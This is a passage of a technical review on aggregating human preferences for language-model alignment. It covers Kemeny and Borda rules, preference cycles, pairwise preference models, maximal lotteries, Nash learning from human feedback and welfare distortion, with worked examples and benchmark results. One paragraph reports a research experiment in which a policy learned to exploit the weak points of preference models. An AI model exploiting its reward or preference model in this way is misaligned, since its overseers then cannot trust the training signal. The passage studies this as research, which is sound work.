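$$21 + 2\,\sigma\left(\tfrac{r_B - r_A}{\tau}\right) + 4\,\sigma\left(\tfrac{r_C - r_B}{\tau}\right) + 12\,\sigma\left(\tfrac{r_A - r_C}{\tau}\right).$$

The multipliers 2, 4 and 12 are the majorities' margins in votes. The rewards cannot match all three majorities, so at least one of the three terms must be large. Making the first term large adds the least to the loss, which then approaches 23, the number of comparisons that contradict the ranking B, C, A.

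If there is a Condorcet winner, all of its margins are positive, so by the same algebra, raising its reward always lowers the loss. Lanctot and colleagues use this to prove that the Condorcet winner has the highest permitted reward wherever the loss is lowest. They give an example with the same voting pattern as the five annotators in the previous section. The standard fit put B first there, but this loss puts the Condorcet winner, A, first.

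Spreading the rewards further apart can keep lowering the loss, so the method needs to limit their range. With $\tau = 1$ and rewards between 0 and 100, the rewards that minimize the loss for the 20 annotators are 100 for B, about 50 for C and 0 for A. Those gaps reflect the permitted range, not the sizes of the majorities, and a developer would have to rescale them before training a policy. If the range is small compared with $\tau$, the curve is nearly straight, and reducing the loss raises C's reward fastest, much as a Borda score would.

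The smoothed loss also has local minima, where gradient descent can stop before reaching the best solution. Lanctot and colleagues tested gradient descent on this loss with 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. On sets with up to ten alternatives, where they could compute Kemeny's ranking exactly, its ranking differed from Kemeny's on at most 4.3% of pairs on average. When a Condorcet winner existed, gradient descent put it first in at least 92% of cases for sets of up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% for larger sets.

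These tests gave each alternative its own score, so they do not show how a reward model would behave. An and colleagues propose the same loss for reward models and call it Soft Kemeny. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the best solution contradicts no more comparisons than any other ranking the model can produce. But their experiments used simulated preferences and also gave each of the five to nine alternatives its own score.

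An and colleagues list a version of Kemeny's rule limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce as satisfying unanimity, but Ge and colleagues prove that it does not. If no linear reward can produce the ideal ranking, the available ranking with the fewest disagreements may reverse a unanimous preference to avoid several smaller conflicts.

An and colleagues also propose a loss called Soft Copeland. They show that it favours the majority's choice within a single pair, but do not prove that it ranks several responses by their Copeland scores. When its curve becomes a sharp step, each comparison adds −1 if the rewards agree with it and +1 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty on large gaps, the loss then counts disagreements, so its target is Kemeny's ranking too.

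### Data that these rules need

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every recorded preference looks unanimous. Rules that require the reward to match unanimous preferences can then have no solution. For example, if three people each label a different pair and their labels form a cycle, all three preferences count as unanimous, but no reward can match them all. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every annotator gives a complete ranking.

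Several labels per pair help, but unanimity is hard to establish from a sample. If 95% of people prefer one response to another, there is about a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it. Narrow majorities are also hard to identify, as the error rates for majority labels in the previous section showed. Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a set of weights to each annotator's comparisons and using it to predict that person's full ranking. This needs fewer labels per pair, but the dataset must record who made each comparison.

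The weighted loss for near-duplicates has a similar requirement. Its guarantee assumes many comparisons of each pair, but a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative, which would give each alternative more comparisons.

The smoothed version of Kemeny's rule is easier to apply because it uses the same list of comparisons as the logistic loss. But when each pair has one label, it can reflect the population's majorities only if the reward model pools evidence from similar prompts and responses. Otherwise it minimises disagreement with the one person who labelled each pair.

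Even with perfect data, every ranking of A, B and C overrules at least one of the 20 annotators' majority preferences. Equal rewards for all three would reverse none of them, but would also ignore the 16 annotators who prefer C to A. Kemeny's rule and the edge-removal shortcut both overrule the smallest majority, the 11 who prefer A to B. If a developer then trains a policy hard on that reward, the policy will nearly always produce B, although most of the annotators prefer A to B.

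## Models that score pairs of responses

Every rule in the previous section gives each response one number, so none can match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle. A model that takes two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first can. It can return 0.55 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.80 for C over A, the same proportions as in the 20 annotators' votes.

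### Reading both responses together

The most direct design is a language model that takes the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that the first response is preferred. Developers train it, like a reward model, to make the recorded winners as probable as possible, but they don't assume that each choice depends on a difference in rewards. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) notes that the best possible output for each pair is then the true preference probability. Such a network can in principle represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle.

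A model that scores pairs can also give inconsistent probabilities when the order of the responses changes. Suppose it gives A a 62% chance of beating B when A comes first, and B a 52% chance of beating A when B comes first. The two figures should add up to 100%, but their sum is 114%. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the way language models process text, in which the network's representation of the second response can depend on the first, but not the reverse.

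Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses during training, which discourages a general bias toward the first one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the outputs remain highly asymmetric even so. A developer can also run the network in both orders and average the results, which in the example gives A a probability of (0.62 + 0.48)/2 = 0.55. This takes twice the computation, but the probabilities for A and B then always add up to 1.

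The other difficulty is the amount of computation. A reward model evaluates each of K responses once, while a model that scores pairs needs K(K−1)/2 evaluations to compare them all, which is 10 for five responses and 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. Each evaluation is also longer because it covers two responses. This matters most to developers who sample many responses to a prompt and keep the best.

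### One vector per response

Zhang and colleagues proposed the General Preference Model to avoid both problems. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a short list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single reward. A fixed formula then compares two vectors. In two dimensions, if response $i$ has the vector $(a_i, b_i)$, the score of $i$ against $j$ is

$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\big(s(i,j)\big).$$

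Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score but keeps its size, a property called antisymmetry. The probabilities that each response is preferred over the other therefore always add up to 1. Comparing K responses takes K runs of the language model, and the remaining arithmetic takes almost no compute.

The formula has a simple geometric meaning. If both vectors have length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$, measured anticlockwise. A response beats the ones that lie less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to the ones less than half a turn behind. Three vectors at 120 degrees to each other therefore form a cycle:

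| Response | Angle | Vector | Score against the next response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | against B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87 |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | against C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87 |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | against A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 |

Each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or 70%. Multiplying every score by 0.8 lowers this probability to two thirds, the same as in the textbook cycle.

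Vectors of different lengths can reproduce uneven cycles too. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (−0.29, 0.20) for B and (0, −1.39) for C match the percentages among the 20 annotators: 55% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 80% for C over A. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has the same second number. If that number is 1, the score is $a_i - a_j$, a difference in rewards.

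Longer vectors consist of several such pairs, each describing a plane, and the model adds the scores from all the planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that for an even number K of responses, vectors with K numbers can reproduce any set of percentages, as long as none is 0 or 100. Their experiments used vectors with two to eight numbers.

The practical version also scales every vector to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded, and weights each plane using a gate computed from the prompt. With this scaling, the two-number version, which has only one plane, cannot fit the 20 annotators exactly. In a three-way cycle of equally long vectors, no score can exceed the sum of the other two, but C's score of 1.39 against A is more than 0.20 + 0.41. Adding a second plane solves this, because vectors with the same total length can then have different lengths in the first plane.

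Comparing vectors also has a limitation that adding dimensions doesn't remove. The General Preference Model has to summarise each solution to a maths problem without access to the other, whereas a network that reads both together can look for the step where they differ.

### An older model of blades and chests

Chen and Joachims (2016) had already used vectors to represent cycles in *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data*. Their blade-chest model gives each competitor one vector for attack, the blade, and one for defence, the chest. In one version, a competitor gains an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, placing Rock's blade at Scissors' chest, Scissors' blade at Paper's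 chest, and Paper's blade at Rock's chest.

Another version multiplies blades by chests instead of measuring distances. When each blade and chest is a single number, its formula matches the two-dimensional score above. The General Preference Model adds a language model that produces the vectors from text, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

The blade-chest model can need many parameters to score pairs flexibly. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) reports that it performs well when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of competitors, $n$. The model then has on the order of $n^2$ parameters, about as many as there are pairs.

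### Tests on constructed cycles

To test whether the General Preference Model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues used the four sets of cyclic comparisons mentioned earlier. They built the sets from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt where A was rated above B on one criterion, B above C on another, and C above A on the criterion chosen for the last pair. In each pair, they labelled the response with the higher rating on that pair's criterion as preferred. Each set had 216 to 363 instances.

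The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the labels in all four datasets. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained from the same small language model, Gemma-2B-it, predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, but it is better to compare them with the highest accuracy any reward could achieve. If each cycle contributes all three comparisons, a reward can get at most two of them right, or 66.7%. Three of the four reward models came close to that limit.

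The perfect scores show that the vectors work as intended. They are weaker evidence of how the vectors would perform on new prompts, because the researchers trained for 50 passes over each small dataset and tested on different pairs from the same dataset.

### Adding a reward to the vectors

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* objects that the General Preference Model uses the same vectors to rank responses by quality and to represent cycles among them. These two uses can conflict. Suppose A, B and C still form a cycle, and a fourth response, D, is better than all three. In the two-dimensional example, D beats only the responses less than half a turn ahead of it. Since A, B and C are spread evenly round the circle, no half-turn contains all three, so there is no position from which D beats them all.

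Four dimensions are enough to represent a cycle among A, B and C together with a dominant response D. The cycle can occupy one plane, while the other holds a single shared vector for A, B and C and a vector at right angles to it for D. The paper also states that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented together with a dominant response. Its proof does not establish this, because it assumes that the cycle's vectors repeat the same circle in every plane. The whole circle could instead go in one plane, with another used for D, as in the four-dimensional construction.

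A four-dimensional model can still have too few dimensions to match exact preference percentages. If five responses each beat two of the others and lose to two, always by the same margin, the model needs all four dimensions to reproduce those percentages. Adding a sixth response that beats all five would require two more dimensions.

The paper's remedy is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which outputs both a reward and a vector for each response and adds their contributions:

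$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + c(i,j).$$

Here $c(i,j)$ is the General Preference Model's score. Because that score is bounded, a large enough reward for D outweighs it, and D beats the others whatever cycle they form. The reward and the vector come from the same run of the language model, so K responses still need only K runs.

This form can reproduce the 20 annotators' percentages exactly. The rewards are the scores from the earlier split of the log-odds, and three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, supply the circulating part. The vectors average to zero, which keeps the two parts separate. Training does not guarantee a zero average. In one trained model, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), so the vectors also represented some of the ranking.

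The researchers also tested the model on more data built from UltraFeedback, adding a fourth response rated higher than the three in the cycle. Models first learned that this response wins, which raised accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. The two-dimensional General Preference Model, however, failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

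### Cycles or capacity?

Most of the evidence on ordinary preferences comes from two benchmarks. In RewardBench, a model chooses the better of two responses. In RewardBench 2, it mostly chooses the best of four. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first column of results comes from Zhang and colleagues (2025), and the other two come from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, which retrained all the models. Both papers trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection.

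| Language model | Scoring model | RewardBench, 2025 | RewardBench, retrained | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 55.93 |
| Gemma-2B-it | General Preference, 2 dimensions | 80.33 | 80.99 | 55.32 |
| Gemma-2B-it | General Preference, 4 dimensions | 80.43 | 80.79 | 56.40 |
| Gemma-2B-it | Hybrid, reward plus 2 dimensions | – | 82.20 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bradley–Terry | 90.56 | 90.46 | 70.10 |
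| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General Preference, 2 dimensions | 91.37 | 91.14 | 70.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General Preference, 4 dimensions | 91.60 | 91.08 | 69.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hybrid, reward plus 2 dimensions | – | 91.84 | 70.95 |

The main result in 2025 was a gain of 7.44 percentage points on Gemma, from 74.85% to 82.29%, with six dimensions. On the larger Llama model, the best gain was 1.34 points, with eight dimensions. Much of the Gemma gain seems to come from a weak baseline. When the second group retrained the Bradley–Terry model, its score rose by 4.9 points, and the advantage of the two-dimensional General Preference Model fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. On RewardBench 2, the General Preference Model did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry with both language models.

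The hybrid model scores about one point higher in both retrained comparisons. This lead probably does not come from representing cycles, because neither benchmark requires it. When an item has one correct response, a plain reward gets the item right by scoring that response highest. Representing cycles could still help indirectly. If some training comparisons conflict, a plain reward has to compromise between them, while a hybrid model can use its vectors to fit the conflict, so that it distorts the rewards less. The benchmark scores alone cannot separate this benefit from the effect of a more flexible final layer.

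Several details suggest that the explanation is flexibility or chance. The two-dimensional hybrid model is a restricted version of a four-dimensional General Preference Model, apart from the limits each places on the size of its outputs. Its lead over that model suggests that it is easier to train, since it can't represent a wider range of preferences. Small design changes also matter about as much as the choice of model. Replacing the prompt-dependent gate with a constant lowered one hybrid model's average by 1.14 points on Gemma and raised another's by 0.37 on Llama.

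The paper also highlights the part of RewardBench 2 where items have several equally valid answers. On Llama, the hybrid model scored 74.51% on this part (76 of 102 items), and the best alternatives scored 73.53% (75 items).

Outside these benchmarks, Bakshi and colleagues' Arena results showed almost no benefit from representing cycles. A more informative test would use prompts where annotators had judged all three pairs among three responses, and would compare a pair model with an equally flexible model that cannot represent cycles. If the pair model did better on held-out comparisons, the gain would have to come from representing cycles.

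### The cost in labels

If a true reward exists, a model that assumes one needs less data to learn it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) shows this with a simple example. Annotators label every pair among K responses equally often, and the true probability that one response is preferred to another is one half plus the difference between their rewards. A general estimator estimates each pair's preference from that pair's labels alone. A reward estimator averages each response's results against all the others, so comparisons of A with C and of B with C also help estimate the preference between A and B.

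Formenti and colleagues prove error bounds for both estimators, and the general estimator's bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of responses. When the splits are close to even, the general estimator needs about $K/2$ times as many labels as the other to reach the same accuracy on a typical pair. That is twice as many for four responses and 50 times as many for a hundred.

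The reward estimator can be more accurate than separate estimates for each pair, even when the preferences are cyclic. For the 20 annotators, it is off by 15 percentage points on every pair, however many labels we collect. But with one label per pair, its mean squared error is at most 0.17, compared with 0.22 for separate estimates, because it varies less from sample to sample. Separate estimates are more accurate only with four or more labels per pair, and most preference datasets have one.

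This example exaggerates the cost for the General Preference Model, which doesn't estimate each pair separately. Its vectors have few dimensions and come from one network, so it also pools information across comparisons. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, analyse this middle ground. They assume that a small number of dimensions accounts for most of the table of pair scores, but they don't assume any ranking. For $n$ items with a share $p$ of the pairs compared, the mean squared error of their estimated probabilities is at most of order

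$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{pn}},$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the table. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. If a more complex pattern of preferences doubles $C$, keeping the same error bound takes four times as many items, or four times the share of pairs compared.

A more flexible model can still be worth its drawbacks where intransitivity is common. Lee and Chen's method predicted results in the video game StarCraft II better than Bradley–Terry did. In their fitted model, more than 70% of the sets of three players violated a strict definition of transitivity, which many sets without a cycle also violate. They report that the method also performs well when preferences are mostly transitive.

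Larger errors also give a policy more to exploit, since training favours the responses that a model overrates. Formenti and colleagues give this as a reason to expect policies to exploit general preference models more, but they call the argument heuristic. In their main experiments, they trained five models with the General Preference Model's architecture, and then trained two policies. One policy wrote responses meant to limit disagreement among the five models, and the other answered with alternatives meant to increase it.

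The share of response pairs on which the models disagreed strongly rose from 10% to 33.7%. The share on which they disagreed strongly and their average preference also contradicted an AI judge's rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. A policy can therefore learn to find the weak points of a model that scores pairs. The experiments do not show whether scalar reward models would have fewer.

### From pair scores to a response

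Even a pair model with no errors would not settle which response a developer should give. For the 20 annotators, its predictions would form a cycle, so each of A, B and C would lose to one of the others. The developer could average each response's chances of beating the other two, but those averages are the Borda scores, which give the same ranking as the standard fit and don't show the cycle. To use the cycle, the developer has to choose a policy by how it fares against other policies, and that policy may need to give each of A, B and C some of the time.

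## Choosing a policy from pairwise preferences

Two policies can compete on a prompt. Each produces a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. Let $P(\pi \text{ over } \pi')$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ wins against policy $\pi'$. A developer who wants a policy that holds up against every rival can choose the one with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ over } \pi').$$

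A policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy wins at least 50% of the time on average against every rival.

For one prompt with a finite list of responses, this policy is a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it independently in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* describes maximal lotteries as "probabilistic Condorcet winners". Even when a cycle leaves no single response unbeaten, some mixture of responses is unbeaten. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that a language model with the best worst-case win rate produces the maximal lottery, if a person who is indifferent between two responses counts as half a vote for each.

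### The mixture for the 20 annotators

In the running example, C beats A by 60 percentage points (80% to 20%) and loses to B by 20. The mixture must therefore choose B at least three times as often as A to keep C from beating it on average. A beats B by 10 points and loses to C by 60, so the mixture must choose B at most six times as often as C to keep A from beating it. The only mixture that also keeps B from beating it chooses A with probability 2/9, B with probability 6/9 and C with probability 1/9. The table gives each response's chance of winning against A, B and C separately and against the mixture.

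| Response | Against A (2/9) | Against B (6/9) | Against C (1/9) | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

No single response beats the mixture. A rival policy that mixes responses can't beat it either, because the rival's result is an average of the figures in the last column.

C has the lowest probability, although the standard fit ranks it first. In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's large majority over A therefore raises the probability of B, the response that beats C. C's probability is low because A beats B only narrowly.

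*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that Kreweras proposed a version based on majorities alone. That version ignores the margins, so it would give A, B and C a third each.

A maximal lottery is usually unique. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), the exceptions are negligible, and there are none when an odd number of voters all have strict rankings. Linear programming finds the lottery efficiently for a fixed list of responses.

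The lottery also avoids some problems of Borda scores. A developer can put A, B or C first in the standard fit by changing how often each is sampled, but this doesn't change the three pooled preferences, so the lottery stays the same. Adding exact copies of one option also leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. If the list contains three identical versions of C, for example, they share C's probability of 1/9.

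Maximal lotteries also satisfy population consistency, which means that if the rule gives the same lottery for two separate groups, it gives that lottery for the combined group too. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* reports that no deterministic rule can have both this property and indifference to copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that randomisation prevents some of the strategic voting that affects deterministic rules.

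### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses for a linear programme to be practical. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead proposed training a policy towards the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They first fit a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and then train the policy on the game defined by those predictions.

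As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. It applies to both players, so the first player maximises, and the second minimises,

$$P(\pi \text{ over } \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For any β above zero, this game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy there. That policy satisfies

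$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \text{ over } \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy, with the reward replaced by the response's chance of beating the policy's own output. The difference matters when preferences form a cycle, because B's chance of winning rises as C becomes more common, which limits how far the policy can move towards C.

The next table gives the equilibrium for the 20 annotators when the reference model produces A, B and C equally often.

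| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| Approaching 0 | 22% | 67% | 11% |

With a weak penalty, the policy settles on a mixture, whereas the policy trained on the standard fit's rewards approaches 100% C. β isn't directly comparable between the two cases, because rewards and chances of winning have different scales.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a policy to beat its previous version, with no penalty. If the first version is an even mixture of the three responses, C does best against it. The best reply to C is B, the best reply to B is A, and the best reply to A is C, so the policy cycles forever. The developer could instead train each new version to beat the mixture of all earlier ones. That mixture converges to the maximal lottery, but storing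 and running many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage and compute.

Nash-MD, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues, avoids storing past policies. At each step, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. To compute the blend, the algorithm raises each model's probability for a response to a power that sets that model's influence, multiplies the two results, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. It then increases the probability of responses that tend to beat this opponent.

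The current policy itself provably converges. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. With β at 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of every response separately, which it can't do with a neural network.

The version for language models samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent. The pair model estimates the chance that the policy's response wins, and a reinforcement learning step uses that estimate, minus the penalty, as its reward.

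Munos and colleagues tested this on summarising posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from the best Nash-MD model to those from an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play, where the opponent is the current policy, won 48.9% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. A policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model won 14.8%, which suggests that the choice of opponent matters a great deal. The researchers say they did not aim to show that one approach is superior. The RLHF model learned from a reward model and the others from a pair model, so part of the difference could come from how well each predicted preferences.

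Pásztor and colleagues list nine later methods for finding exact or approximate equilibria. SPO samples several responses from the current policy and uses each one's win rate against the others as its reward. Online IPO, SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization fit the policy directly to judgments of its own recent responses, much as DPO fits a policy to comparisons. EGPO takes a trial step and uses the result to choose the actual update, which reduces circling.

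Pásztor and colleagues also compared Nash-MD with a reward-based method, training both from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The pair model was built from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate responses on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. It scored the Nash-MD responses above those from the reward-based method 60.7% of the time. No people judged these responses, and they might choose differently from the pair model.

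### When the solution is one response

Liu and colleagues proved that when no two responses tie, the solution without a penalty puts all its probability on one response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. The solution is then unique, and that response is the Condorcet winner.

If a policy always gives the same response and a majority prefers another, a rival can win by always giving the other one. A policy that always gives the same response is therefore unbeatable only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, a policy that always gives the Condorcet winner never loses on average, and it beats any policy that sometimes gives something else.

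Condorcet cycles elsewhere in the list do not change the solution. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, a fourth response beats three that form a cycle, so the solution is to give the fourth response every time, even though its majorities are only 51% to 53%.

If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the solution mixes at least three responses, because a mixture of only two would lose to whichever of them beats the other. These responses all come from the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it, but some members of that group may have zero probability. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle and the solution is an even mixture of three of them.

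They argue that these mixtures preserve minority preferences, which an RLHF policy can lose by collapsing to one response, but this is only partly true. With only two responses, the solution always gives the majority's choice, whereas Xiao and colleagues propose matching the split. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't follow the number of supporters. Eight of the 20 annotators rank B first and eight rank C first, but the lottery gives B six times as often as C.

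Liu and colleagues also calculated how often mixtures should occur. If an odd number $m$ of annotators rank $n$ responses according to the Luce model, with weights between fixed positive bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as $n^{-(m-1)/(m+1)}$. With three annotators this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the known rate for impartial culture. Like their theorem on cycles, this result assumes a fixed panel drawn from a population without cycles, so mixing responses to suit the panel would preserve sampling error rather than diverse opinions.

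When the pooled preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and no responses tie, the Condorcet winner is the response with the highest reward. Without a penalty, RLHF and Nash learning then both give that response.

### What comparisons say about welfare

A policy that no other policy beats may still benefit people less than another policy would. A person's utility for a response is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the response benefits them. A response's welfare is its average utility across people, and a policy's welfare is the average welfare of the responses it produces.

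*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person compares responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A person with utilities $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ prefers A with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(A)-u(B)))$. The number η (eta), the same for everyone, sets how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. If η is 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

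Pooled comparisons do not determine welfare, even with unlimited data. Suppose η is 5, a tenth of people value B at 1 and A at 0, and the rest value A at 0.044 and B at 0. The first group picks B 99.3% of the time, and the second picks A 55.5% of the time. The votes split evenly overall, although B's welfare is 0.10 and A's is 0.04. The votes would also split evenly if everyone were indifferent, or if A and B swapped roles.

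The logistic curve causes this problem because it flattens out. The first group's stake is 23 times as large as the second group's, but it moves their choices only nine times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless the curve is a straight line, different populations can have the same pooled preferences but different welfare.

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the policy's welfare in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the policy could provide half the welfare of the best one. Their main comparison assumes unlimited comparisons, each between two responses drawn independently from the same distribution. Without a penalty, the distortion of the Nash solution is

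$$F = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Bradley–Terry reward learning picks the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most $F^2$, which grows like η², and for large η it is at least about η.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the Nash solution | Upper bound for reward learning |
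|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bound for the Nash solution follows from the fact that it wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest welfare. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

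Let $u$ be a person's utility for a response from the Nash solution and $v$ their utility for one from the policy with the highest welfare. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is at least zero, so the right side is too. The Nash solution's welfare is therefore at least $4\ell$ times the highest possible welfare, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals $F$. Reward learning has a weaker bound because its proof uses such an inequality twice, once to compare the chosen response with an average competitor and once to compare the best response with an average competitor.

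If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $F$ when there are many responses. The proof extends the example of A and B. One response has a small group of devoted supporters, and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every pair splits evenly, so the data don't show which response has the supporters. Any method can therefore only guess, and with a hundred responses the guess will usually be wrong.

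The gap widens when the policy has to stay near a reference model. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which one response appears in most comparisons but the reference model almost never produces it. The reward fits comparisons with that response well but misorders the two responses that the policy can choose between. Measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model, the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with η, while the bound for the Nash solution remains $F$. The example requires the comparisons to come from a distribution very different from the reference model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two match.

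These are worst cases, and reward learning can do better on a particular prompt. Suppose each of the 20 annotators values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. C's welfare is then 0.60, while the maximal lottery's is 0.50, the same as choosing among A, B and C at random. The lottery's welfare is 0.50 because it ties with each of the three responses, and evenly spaced utilities make welfare equal to the Borda score. Other utilities could favour the lottery, but the rankings don't show which utilities people have.

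The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that a policy can achieve the same bound for every group in a specified list, even when groups overlap, if it is given each user's group memberships. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for their method. The improvement comes from giving different mixtures to different people, which standard Nash learning doesn't do.

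### Letting one policy answer first

In the Nash game, neither player sees the other's response before choosing. Pásztor and colleagues instead have the policies move in turn, as in the games that the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied. A leader gives a response. A follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. The leader is trained to expect this, so without a penalty it chooses

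$$y^* \in \arg\max_{y}\,\min_{y'}\; P(y \text{ over } y').$$

The leader has no reason to randomise, because the follower sees its actual response. For the 20 annotators, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader loses 80% of the time with A, 55% with B and 60% with C, so it gives B. Voting theorists call this the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

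The follower becomes useful when a user rejects the first answer. If it follows B with A and A with C, the user sees all three responses in three attempts. Three independent draws from the maximal lottery include an annotator's favourite only 61% of the time, on average across the 20 annotators. In the textbook cycle, where the lottery is even, the figure is 70%. However, in a three-way cycle, a developer could get the same benefit by telling the model not to repeat itself. With more responses, the follower's advantage depends on whether this user also wants the response that most people prefer to the last one.

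In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the leader did about as well as Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of their comparisons. The follower's revisions won 59.4% against Nash-MD and 60.5% against the leader's responses. Part of this gain may come from the extra computation of a second round of generation. But when Nash-MD was given the same instruction to improve its own answer, its revisions won only 49.3%. Training a policy specifically to revise therefore seems to have helped.

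Results were mixed on a larger model with eight billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, training raised the length-adjusted win rate from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and to 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, training raised the score from 67.5% to 71.7% for the leader but lowered it to 61.9% for the follower.

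Pásztor and colleagues' convergence guarantee covers only the average of past policies. In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues proved a stronger result for a general leader–follower game with a penalty on both players. The game has one equilibrium, and with suitable step sizes, the current policies converge to it, with the remaining error shrinking by a constant factor each step. Like the proof for Nash-MD, this one assumes that the algorithm can set every probability separately.

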